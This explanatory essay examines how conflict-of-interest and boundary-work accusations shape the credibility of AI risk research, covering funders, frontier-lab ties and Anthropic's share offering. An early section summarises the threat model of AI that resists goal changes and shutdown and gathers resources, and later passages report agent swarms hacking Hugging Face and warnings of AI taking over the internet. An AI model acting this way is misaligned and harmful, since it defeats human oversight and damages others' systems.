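# How accusations of financial interest have shaped the credibility of AI risk research

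## What do boundary-work and conflict of interest mean in the dispute over AI risk?

AI risk research is technical, forecasting and policy work on whether advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction, and how to prevent it. Critics accuse researchers in the field of serving AI companies, wealthy donors or their own careers. The researchers often return the accusation by asking who profits when the public stops worrying. Such exchanges are much older than AI. Sociologists study them as boundary-work, and doctors and medical editors have argued for decades about conflict of interest, a related but separate idea.

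Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish two main kinds of warning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first concerns accidents and misuse, such as an AI system that helps a small group design a deadly pathogen. The second, which takes up more of the literature, concerns AI that pursues goals its makers never intended. That argument starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what we want, as in the story of King Midas, whose wish for gold left him unable to eat. Whatever its final goal, a capable system would have reason to keep running, gather resources and resist changes to the goal, because these help with almost any aim. If it could also improve itself, it might quickly surpass human intelligence. By the time people noticed the problem and tried to shut it down, it might be able to stop them. Much of this is about systems that do not exist yet, so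 readers must rely on the judgment of whoever is making the case, which is probably one reason motives come up so often.

Some of these researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at nonprofits, universities or government bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute. The field has few of the usual outward marks of a science. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it when they collected its papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They had to gather some of the papers from the websites of labs and individual researchers, who often publish new work as preprints and blog posts.

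Many people came to the subject of AI risk through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among Oxford philosophers interested in how much good a given donation does, and its members have since put money and careers into global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the movement's influence on AI safety as heavy and attributes it to the view that reducing the risk of extinction is a long-term moral priority. The largest philanthropic funder of AI risk research, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), has close ties to the movement, as does much of the field's social life. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026),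 found a close-knit community with its own forums, forecasting platforms, prize competitions and jargon. Its members relied heavily on trust and reputation, had more influence on policy than their numbers would suggest, and ran some risk of all thinking alike. Critics can therefore attack the field's ideology as easily as its funding, and many do both at once.

### Boundary-work

Boundary-work is the effort to win or deny authority by drawing a line between real science and something else, such as ideology, advocacy or marketing. Philosophers have long looked for a test that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the rule that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn instead studied how scientists draw the line in practice,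 when a university post or a government grant depends on it.

Gieryn's fullest example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted public money and university places for science. Two groups stood in his way. The clergy had authority over education and public beliefs about nature, while engineers had built the steam engine and the telegraph, by popular account without much help from scientists. Tyndall argued against the clergy by presenting science as useful and empirical, always ready to check its theories against the facts. When he compared scientists with engineers, he instead described science as theoretical and pure, a part of high culture that needed no practical justification. Although he was campaigning for funds himself, he said that the discoverer wanted knowledge while the practical man "wishes to make money", and he blamed the slow spread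 of improvements in workshops partly on "the greed for wealth".

Tyndall was trying to expand the authority of science into territory that others held, which is one of three purposes Gieryn found in boundary-work. Another is to expel rivals who also call themselves scientists, which Gieryn called "monopolization". In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, anatomists did this to the phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. The anatomists said that religious and political ambitions had spoiled the phrenologists' objectivity. The anatomists succeeded. The phrenologists' leader, George Combe, failed to get a university chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. The third purpose is to protect scientists' autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences. Gieryn's example is a 1982 report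 from the US National Academy of Sciences, whose panel told officials worried about Soviet use of American research that the leaks came mainly from equipment sales and espionage, and hardly at all from open university science.

Gieryn did not think any of these people were acting in bad faith. Science really is both pure and applied, and Tyndall emphasized whichever side suited the occasion. The target of boundary-work can also be wrong, as phrenology was. Combe held that the cerebellum governed sexual activity and was larger in men than in women, but a critic, the philosopher William Hamilton, ran experiments and found the opposite. That measurement bore on whether phrenology was true, while the opponents' complaint about religious motives bore only on whether anyone should listen to Combe at all.

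Gieryn noted that boundary-work also happens between specialties within a science, and it happens around AI. Most AI safety researchers would probably agree that their field covers any work aimed at reducing harm from AI. In practice, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), they and the organisations that govern AI use a narrower definition, which leaves some of that work outside the field or at its edge. Much of the friction is with AI ethics, the study of harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and other injustices. Outright attacks are rare in research papers, however. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,555 papers from both fields, except for 19 whose full text they could not get. It classed 95.4% as "disengagement", because they hardly dealt with the other side, and only 32 papers as "radical confrontation", because they actively tried to discredit it.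 AI ethics papers were more prone to confrontation. The accusations mostly appear in newspapers, blog posts and social media, where peer review is not required.

### Conflict of interest

Conflict of interest has a more settled definition. *Understanding "interests"* (Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth, 2025) traces it to the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who in 1993 described conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one. The primary interest is whatever the person's professional duty demands, such as a patient's welfare or sound research. The US Institute of Medicine changed the wording slightly in a 2009 report, whose chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence. The change is useful because a risk can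 exist without anything going wrong.

Most secondary interests are respectable. The Institute's list includes money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends or students, and none is a problem until it outweighs the primary interest. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate. The Institute was careful not to claim that money corrupts more than the other interests.

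People accused of a conflict often answer that money would never sway them, but the Institute thought this missed the point because outsiders can rarely work out someone's motives, and an inquiry thorough enough to try would be slow and intrusive. Judging them by their results doesn't help much either, because many of those who rely on the results cannot assess them, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Even sound work can also lose public confidence if it comes out of a compromised setting.

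A researcher at a frontier lab who owns shares in the company and publishes an estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe has a conflict of interest. The primary interest is getting the estimate right, and the shares are a secondary interest. The conflict exists from the day the researcher gets the shares, and it would exist even if the estimate were perfect. A critic can show the conflict by pointing to the shares, but to show bias, the critic would also need some reason to think the estimate would have been different without them. People on both sides of the AI dispute regularly prove the conflict and then talk as if they had proved bias.

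### Whether convictions and careers count

A researcher who owns shares in an AI company has a clear conflict of interest. It is harder to say whether a researcher has one if they own no shares but have believed for fifteen years that AI may kill everyone and have built a career on saying so.

*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) argues that a researcher's training and beliefs are not conflicts of interest. It starts with a 2005 Scottish court case in which a judge held that expert witnesses paid by Imperial Tobacco were less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side, who had spent their careers on the research. Bero and Grundy think the judge had this backwards, and they offer three rules of thumb for recognising a conflict. A person can in principle get rid of a conflict, for example by selling shares, but cannot get rid of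 their training or beliefs. A conflict pushes in a consistent direction, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a question. And a conflict can reach far beyond one person, because a sponsor can amplify a view across a whole field. Bero and Grundy also warn about the effects of excluding people for their opinions, citing an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration kept off advisory committees for "intellectual conflicts". In every instance the decision then favoured industry, and no expert was excluded for supporting a product.

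Many people in medicine disagree. The World Association of Medical Editors counts "intellectual passion" and political or religious beliefs as competing interests, as Ferris and Fletcher (2010) explain in *Conflict of interest in peer-reviewed medical journals*. Wiersma and colleagues argue that the desire for status may motivate people more than money does, and that financial and nonfinancial motives are often too tangled to treat separately. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) examined 206 publications and found that 96% accepted nonfinancial conflicts as real conflicts, while 3% did not. But about two in five of those publications were editorials or commentaries, and only six discussed actual instances. So although the 96% figure is good evidence of what medical writers think, it provides little evidence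 of how much bias convictions cause.

Bero and Grundy's rule about direction seems to be the weak point in their case when applied to AI risk. Researchers may be able to win fame on either side, but a firm belief that AI is dangerous, or that the danger is hype, pushes a researcher's judgment in a predictable direction. Their point about reach holds up better, because one person's conviction affects one person's work, while a foundation that shares the conviction and funds much of a field can influence many researchers. Such a grant meets all three of their tests for a conflict, even though the donor wants no profit from it, because a researcher can turn it down, the direction of its influence is predictable, and the influence spreads. It therefore seems sensible to treat a researcher's beliefs as something to declare and to balance with other views, and to treat dependence on a funder with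 a strong view as a conflict of interest, whether the funder is a company or a charity. Careers are harder to classify. The Institute of Medicine lists professional advancement as a secondary interest, while Bero and Grundy count it among the ordinary interests that every scientist has.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, according to Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

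The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* contained no argument and relied on the names of its signatories. Its preamble gives one aim as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), writers of the standard textbooks and the two most cited computer scientists, and mentioned that Meta's leaders had not signed. In Gieryn's terms, this was a bid to expand authority, which the subject lacked. An academic who had helped to push for the letter told PBS that they had once been mocked for such worries, and David Krueger of Cambridge said that some scientists kept quiet because they feared they would seem to suggest that AI was "doing something magic".

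The signatories differed in their conflicts of interest. The three chief executives plainly had a financial one. Hinton had quit Google earlier that year to speak freely, which removed his employer as a source of conflict, though not necessarily any others. The climate writer Bill McKibben, who also signed, had no obvious stake in AI.

Some of the replies kept to the evidence. In *Existential Risk?*, Andrew Ng, another prominent computer scientist, wrote that he really respected some of the signatories, and then questioned the risk. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the most detailed case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment, and that AI is doing none of these and depends on people for its power and chips. Before AI could manage alone,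 they argued, people would have to automate everything from mining to chip factories, and could intervene at each major step. Readers can dispute all of this without knowing who wrote it. The article also includes a remark near the end about "pseudo-religious fervor", which is more or less what the anatomists said about Combe and gives no information about AI. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, but other Google executives had signed the statement, so anyone who explains these opinions by employer has to account for both.

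In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, the Sheffield roboticist Noel Sharkey first addressed the evidence, saying that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one", a claim that facts could overturn. In his next sentence, he turned to the credibility of the believers, putting most of the risks down to the "Natural stupidity of believing the hype".

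Other sentences make a claim about the risk and also about the people warning of it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks from a technology tend to come from the people who control it. This is a serious claim about the world, but it also implies that several of the signatories are a source of the danger they were warning about. The same essay calls them "a powerful group of AI technologists". Lazar and colleagues do accept, however, that recent advances may have made a rogue AI more likely.

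The most common complaint was that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already doing. Critics often add an accusation about financial interest. The researcher Timnit Gebru, for example, described the talk as a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues examined the distraction argument and found no evidence that fear of extinction had driven up investment in AI. They thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.) Even if the distraction is real, it affects what governments should do first but doesn't change the probability of extinction.

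Other replies addressed only the standing of the people behind the statement. The Los Angeles Times, in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), repeated its columnist Brian Merchant's argument from March, two months before the statement, that for someone in Sam Altman's position at OpenAI, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center's funding opaque and speculated that the publicity might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation, which could give them a say when lawmakers wrote the rules. Neither remark addresses whether AI could kill everyone. Still, the Center had asked the public to trust a list of names, and it is reasonable to ask who is behind such a list and who pays for it. The question Kantrowitz raised about funding also has a factual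 answer, unlike a remark about fervor. The Center did not immediately respond when the Los Angeles Times asked about it that day.

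## Who pays for AI risk research, and how close is it to the AI companies?

Kantrowitz asked who was paying for one nonprofit. Much of the answer to the same question about the whole field is on funders' own pages. Large-scale funding is recent. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours put effective altruists' spending on it at about $40 million in 2019. In 2026 a single foundation expects to commit more than $1 billion.

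### The main funders

That foundation, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. The foundation's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field). In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute.

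The foundation also decides faster than it used to. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and the foundation approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. This may be sensible if time is short, but it gives a few grantmakers a great deal of say over who works in the field and on what.

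The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026 whose numbers are often best guesses, gives these amounts for AI safety at six of the largest philanthropic funders:

| Funder | Main source of its money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
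| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Its own funds; it also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the foundation's own, probably because the two figures cover different grants. By the bulletin's numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about three-quarters of what these six funders gave in 2025 and will supply a little under three-fifths in 2026.

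Most of these funders are linked to Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the team that handles the foundation's AI safety grants. So five of the six funders have had a financial stake in a frontier lab, either directly or through the person whose money they give away. Longview is harder to classify because it mainly recommends grants to other donors.

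We can't infer what donors will fund from their stakes in AI labs. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, committees with the power to veto it, and off-switches, none of which AI company shareholders would obviously welcome. Schmidt Sciences supports some safety research, but more of its AI money goes to useful applications and making AI more capable.

The bulletin leaves out governments and the labs' own safety teams. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and the United States and several other countries have institutes too. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Spending on the labs' safety teams is hard to estimate because their pay and computing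 costs are part of much larger company budgets. Their researchers depend on AI companies more directly than anyone else in the field, so counting only philanthropic funding understates how close the field is to the industry.

Labs also pay for advocacy. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. That is more than Tallinn's fund expects to give in the whole year. (Opponents of regulation have money as well: the political group Leading the Future started with over $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, as Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report.)

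### What the large totals count

Critics often add all of this funding into a single total. The best-known total comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 Weiss-Blatt had counted more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used this research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Weiss-Blatt's total for October 2026 was about $2.88 billion.

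An increase on that scale is unsurprising, given that Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. But a total built from grant announcements can include money meant for later years. For example, Coefficient Giving describes its latest award to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress, as $68 million over three years. The donor list on Epoch AI's *Support us* page shows $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, which is almost exactly a third of that and is presumably the first year's share. A 2026 total based on the funder's announcements would therefore include $68 million, while one based on the recipient's list would include $22.7 million.

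The same dollar can also be counted twice. Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaker, gets its initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and a smaller fund, then regrants it. The safety lab FAR.AI announced over $30 million of commitments from 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its principal supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn's fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University centre that has itself received large grants from Coefficient Giving. The bulletin extrapolates Longview's expected $350 million by doubling six months of growth in a running total on Longview's website.

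Fortune describes the billion dollars as going to efforts to study or mitigate existential risk, a category that includes both lobbyists in Washington and mathematicians working on proofs. A reader who hears the number from Sacks will probably picture the lobbyists. Whether the number is large depends on the comparison. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave about twenty times as much to limiting climate change in 2023 as they gave to AI safety and security in 2024, although the gap must have narrowed since.

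Weiss-Blatt's observation that the money comes from very few people still holds. The bulletin, written by someone in the field for people seeking grants, points to the same conclusion.

### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's standard bearer until his fraud conviction damaged the movement's reputation (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to work on AI, pandemics and other causes. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned together and warned grantees that many promised grants would probably go unpaid, and the bankruptcy managers later tried to recover money that grantees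 had already received.

A total that counts the fund's commitments therefore includes some money that never arrived and some that recipients had to return. The collapse also left the field more dependent on one donor. A summary on the Longterm Wiki describes a significant gap in funding, with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) still the dominant funder.

Bankman-Fried's companies had also put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. For a few months, he was both one of the largest donors to AI risk research and one of the largest investors in a frontier lab. The bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

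### From a grant to OpenAI to a stake in Anthropic

The tie that critics cite most often dates from 2017, when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that stressed safety. The grant was more than three times what the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated the whole field spent that year. It bought no shares, and neither Moskovitz and Tuna nor their foundation owns any part of OpenAI. But the grant did bring influence, because Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board.

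Karnofsky also had personal ties to Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, who advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. The two lived in the same house, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed this in its grant announcement. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei later married. She joined OpenAI in 2018, and in 2021 she and her brother founded Anthropic with five colleagues. Dario is now its chief executive and Daniela its president. Karnofsky stayed at Open Philanthropy until 2024 and joined Anthropic in early 2025.

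For about three years, Karnofsky, a senior figure at the field's largest funder, was married to a founder of the frontier lab Anthropic. That is a conflict of interest on almost any definition. It does not show that any particular grant went to the wrong place. To show that, a critic would have to find decisions that Karnofsky took part in and that favoured Anthropic over a better use of the money. The disclosure in 2017 counts in Open Philanthropy's favour, although disclosing a tie doesn't remove it.

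Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that Moskovitz and his wife moved their Anthropic stake, then worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. Kevin Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claimed in a post on X that the stake now belongs to the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, makes up most of its portfolio and is worth more than $7.7 billion. His post called for a congressional investigation. Good Ventures has not confirmed the number.

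Bass's figure is plausible on a rough check. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' 1.69 billion shares at $99.3 billion, using the latest private price of about $59 a share. Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares in all, counting those it had promised to employees and others, so the whole company was worth about $1 trillion. That is about 16 times the $61.5 billion at which investors had valued it in March 2025. If the foundation had held $500 million of shares throughout, they would have grown to about $8 billion, or somewhat less once new shares had diluted the stake.

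Bass's conclusion from this is much weaker. Good Ventures' money reaches METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Bass infers that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". An employer can set an employee's tasks and stop the pay, but Anthropic doesn't gain that power over METR because a foundation owns Anthropic shares. The foundation itself still has a real conflict of interest. Moskovitz and Tuna no longer stand to get richer from the shares they gave away, but the foundation will have more to spend if Anthropic does well, and people who have devoted their lives to giving money away may care about that nearly as much as about their own wealth.

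Less is public about Tallinn's holdings. Austin Chen, who runs the grant platform Manifund, wrote in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that he suspected both men were "pretty leveraged into AI". Chen is a grantmaker who works with these donors and still had to guess, so researchers who depend on their grants probably can't say much about their funders' financial exposure to AI either.

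### What Anthropic's share offering changes

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Until then, the wealth of its founders and staff was mostly on paper. They will soon be able to sell shares or give them away, which could make them larger donors than Moskovitz and Tallinn.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. If all seven honoured it in full, they would still keep about $28 billion between them at that price. In its filing, the company describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not fixed the recipients or the timing. Most of their shares are also locked up for as long as a year.

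Employees' shares may reach charities sooner. About half of the staff are in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate of $23 billion in employee pledges, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares, valued at $95 each. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the gifts will go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts with no deadline for passing money on to a working charity.

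Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which it owns. The board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline, so the share price can affect both how many shares the fund holds and what they are worth. The price had fallen to $87.64 by November 23, but Fortune reported that by December 4 it was about 45% above the offer price.

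Some of this money may go to causes other than AI risk research. Nonprofits that work on global health and animal welfare hope for a share, and Anthropic says its own fund could pay to help workers affected by AI. Scribner notes that Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, but neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. The journalist Alex Shultz suspects that many of the newly rich employees are effective altruists "hiding in plain sight", and he calls this bad in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026). Nobody has published a breakdown of what these employees intend to support.

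Still, if even one percent of the founders' and employees' pledges went to AI risk research, that would be more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the subject in 2026. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and says that it and the OpenAI Foundation are likely to be the two main channels for the new money. Asked about the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it definitely was not. That has been accurate so far, since most of the $7 billion it has given away across all causes came from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. It may become less accurate if Anthropic's staff become its main donors.

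Alina Maria Stan concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

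The example doesn't quite fit Stan's argument, which implies that the funders of scrutiny have reason to want AI companies in general to prosper. The money behind Redwood's grant has a tie to Anthropic, and the company under investigation, OpenAI, was Anthropic's main rival. A suspicious reader should therefore worry that Redwood would be too harsh on OpenAI. The two pressures could cancel out.

Stan's argument is stronger for the years ahead. Coefficient Giving says it is enlarging organisations now partly so that they can absorb the expected wave of donations. Those organisations will therefore hire people and sign leases in the hope that AI wealth materialises. Chen asked a group of people who know the field how likely the leading labs were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years, and one replied that the chance was "not that low". Such a crash would cut the budgets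 of the labs and of many of the researchers who study them at the same time.

### People who move between labs, funders and nonprofits

Besides money, people's careers link AI risk organisations to AI companies and to one another. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, traces the careers of people at the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent testing of AI. Page Hedley, who now runs the Forum member Guidelight, has advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at Longview, held a fellowship at Georgetown's technology centre and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce, another organisation in the same circle.

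Funders also lose staff to the companies' side and hope to gain some from it. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on AI for disease prevention and treatment. Coefficient Giving says that many people at frontier labs could do more good by starting their own projects, and it has set up a programme, Project Tailwind, to find and fund founders.

Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if BP and Shell were in the AI companies' place and the same charities paid for the inspectors. The comparison is fair as far as appearances go, and he says he is talking about the structure, not anyone's intentions. But his web of connections, which he says he drew with a good deal of help from AI, shows very different relationships as lines on the same chart. Someone who left OpenAI last month and kept their shares has a great deal to gain from flattering it, while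 someone who left years ago and sold theirs has little to gain and may have left because they disagreed with the company. Some movement between AI companies and risk research is also hard to avoid in a small field that needs people who know how the models work.

### Which ties would count as conflicts in medicine

Medicine has rules that help distinguish between kinds of financial ties. Researchers on US Public Health Service grants must report to their institution any shares they own in a private company whose business relates to their work. For a listed company, they must report once the value of their shares plus the past year's payments from the company exceeds $5,000. Interests held by their spouse and dependent children count as their own. The institution then decides whether the interest could significantly affect the research. Medical journals have a separate disclosure form, which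 asks authors about grants, fees, shares and other ties over the past three years.

Equity is the plainest case. Before the offering, an outside researcher would have had to report a single Anthropic share, and now would have to report a holding of 61 shares at the offer price. A safety researcher who works at the company and owns millions of dollars' worth has a far larger conflict but would not have to report it, because the rules exempt shares that researchers hold in their own for-profit employer. Anthropic seems to accept that its shares can compromise a person's judgment. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the board, are meant to be "financially disinterested", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders cannot meet that standard, even with a revocable pledge to give their shares away, because they still own them.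 Giving the shares away would not end their control either. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share, and Sataua points out that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the special share is voted.

A salary from a frontier lab is also a conflict under the Institute of Medicine's definition when the research concerns the lab's products. The Public Health Service rules, which were written with universities in mind, would not count it either, because they also exempt what researchers earn from the institution that employs them.

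Under the Public Health Service rules, Karnofsky would have had to treat the Anthropic shares of his wife, Daniela Amodei, as his own while he worked at Open Philanthropy. The rules would not have covered his tie to Dario Amodei, his brother-in-law, although many people would think it relevant.

A journal's disclosure form would list a grant from Coefficient Giving but not the donor's own investments. A researcher who lives on the grant and owns no shares could therefore fill in the form honestly without mentioning Anthropic. The Institute of Medicine does recognise institutional conflicts of interest, and a foundation that holds billions in Anthropic shares and funds research on Anthropic's models would be a clear example, but the foundation would be responsible for managing that conflict. Ordinary medical disclosure would thus largely leave out the tie that Bass and Bak-Coleman find most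 troubling.

Conflicts of interest from future jobs are even harder to identify, because the journals' form covers only the past. A researcher who hopes to join Anthropic next year has nothing to declare on it. METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes in criticizing METR, could cover such a case because its test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

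## Do AI companies warn of catastrophe because it pays?

A financial tie can bias a researcher without anyone intending it. Many critics of the AI companies make a stronger accusation, that the companies deliberately warn of catastrophe because the warnings make them money. The blogger Scott Alexander lists three versions in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), an essay arguing against them. In one, the warnings are advertising, since software capable of killing everyone must also be capable of running a business. In another, the companies want people to think about extinction instead of the harm their products do now. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which the companies want rules that shut out smaller rivals.

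Critics often make all three accusations together, but they imply different behaviour. A company that issues warnings as advertising needs attention and has no use for a law, whereas one that wants protection from rivals needs a law that burdens them more than itself.

### Warnings as advertising

Many writers have made versions of Brian Merchant's 2023 remark about doomsaying as a marketing strategy. The technology blogger Rod Trent bluntly calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). He points to one week in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put his own estimate of the chance above 10% within ten years. Then Dario Amodei, the chief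 executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and, as the political communication scholar Dave Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), was also boasting of a $30 trillion market for its products.

Critics can accuse AI companies of profiting from their warnings without accusing them of lying, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and investors pay for powerful products. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. The decision probably brought the model more press than an ordinary release would have. OpenAI released the full version that November.

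Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the resignation thread of Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." If the warnings were mainly advertising, we would expect company staff to sound more frightened in public than in private, the opposite of what he reported. This is only one person's account, and he had just quit in protest, but he no longer had a reason to help either company sell anything.

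In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. A company that only wanted customers would be unlikely to make this request. However, the statement also mentions that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which might appeal to investors.

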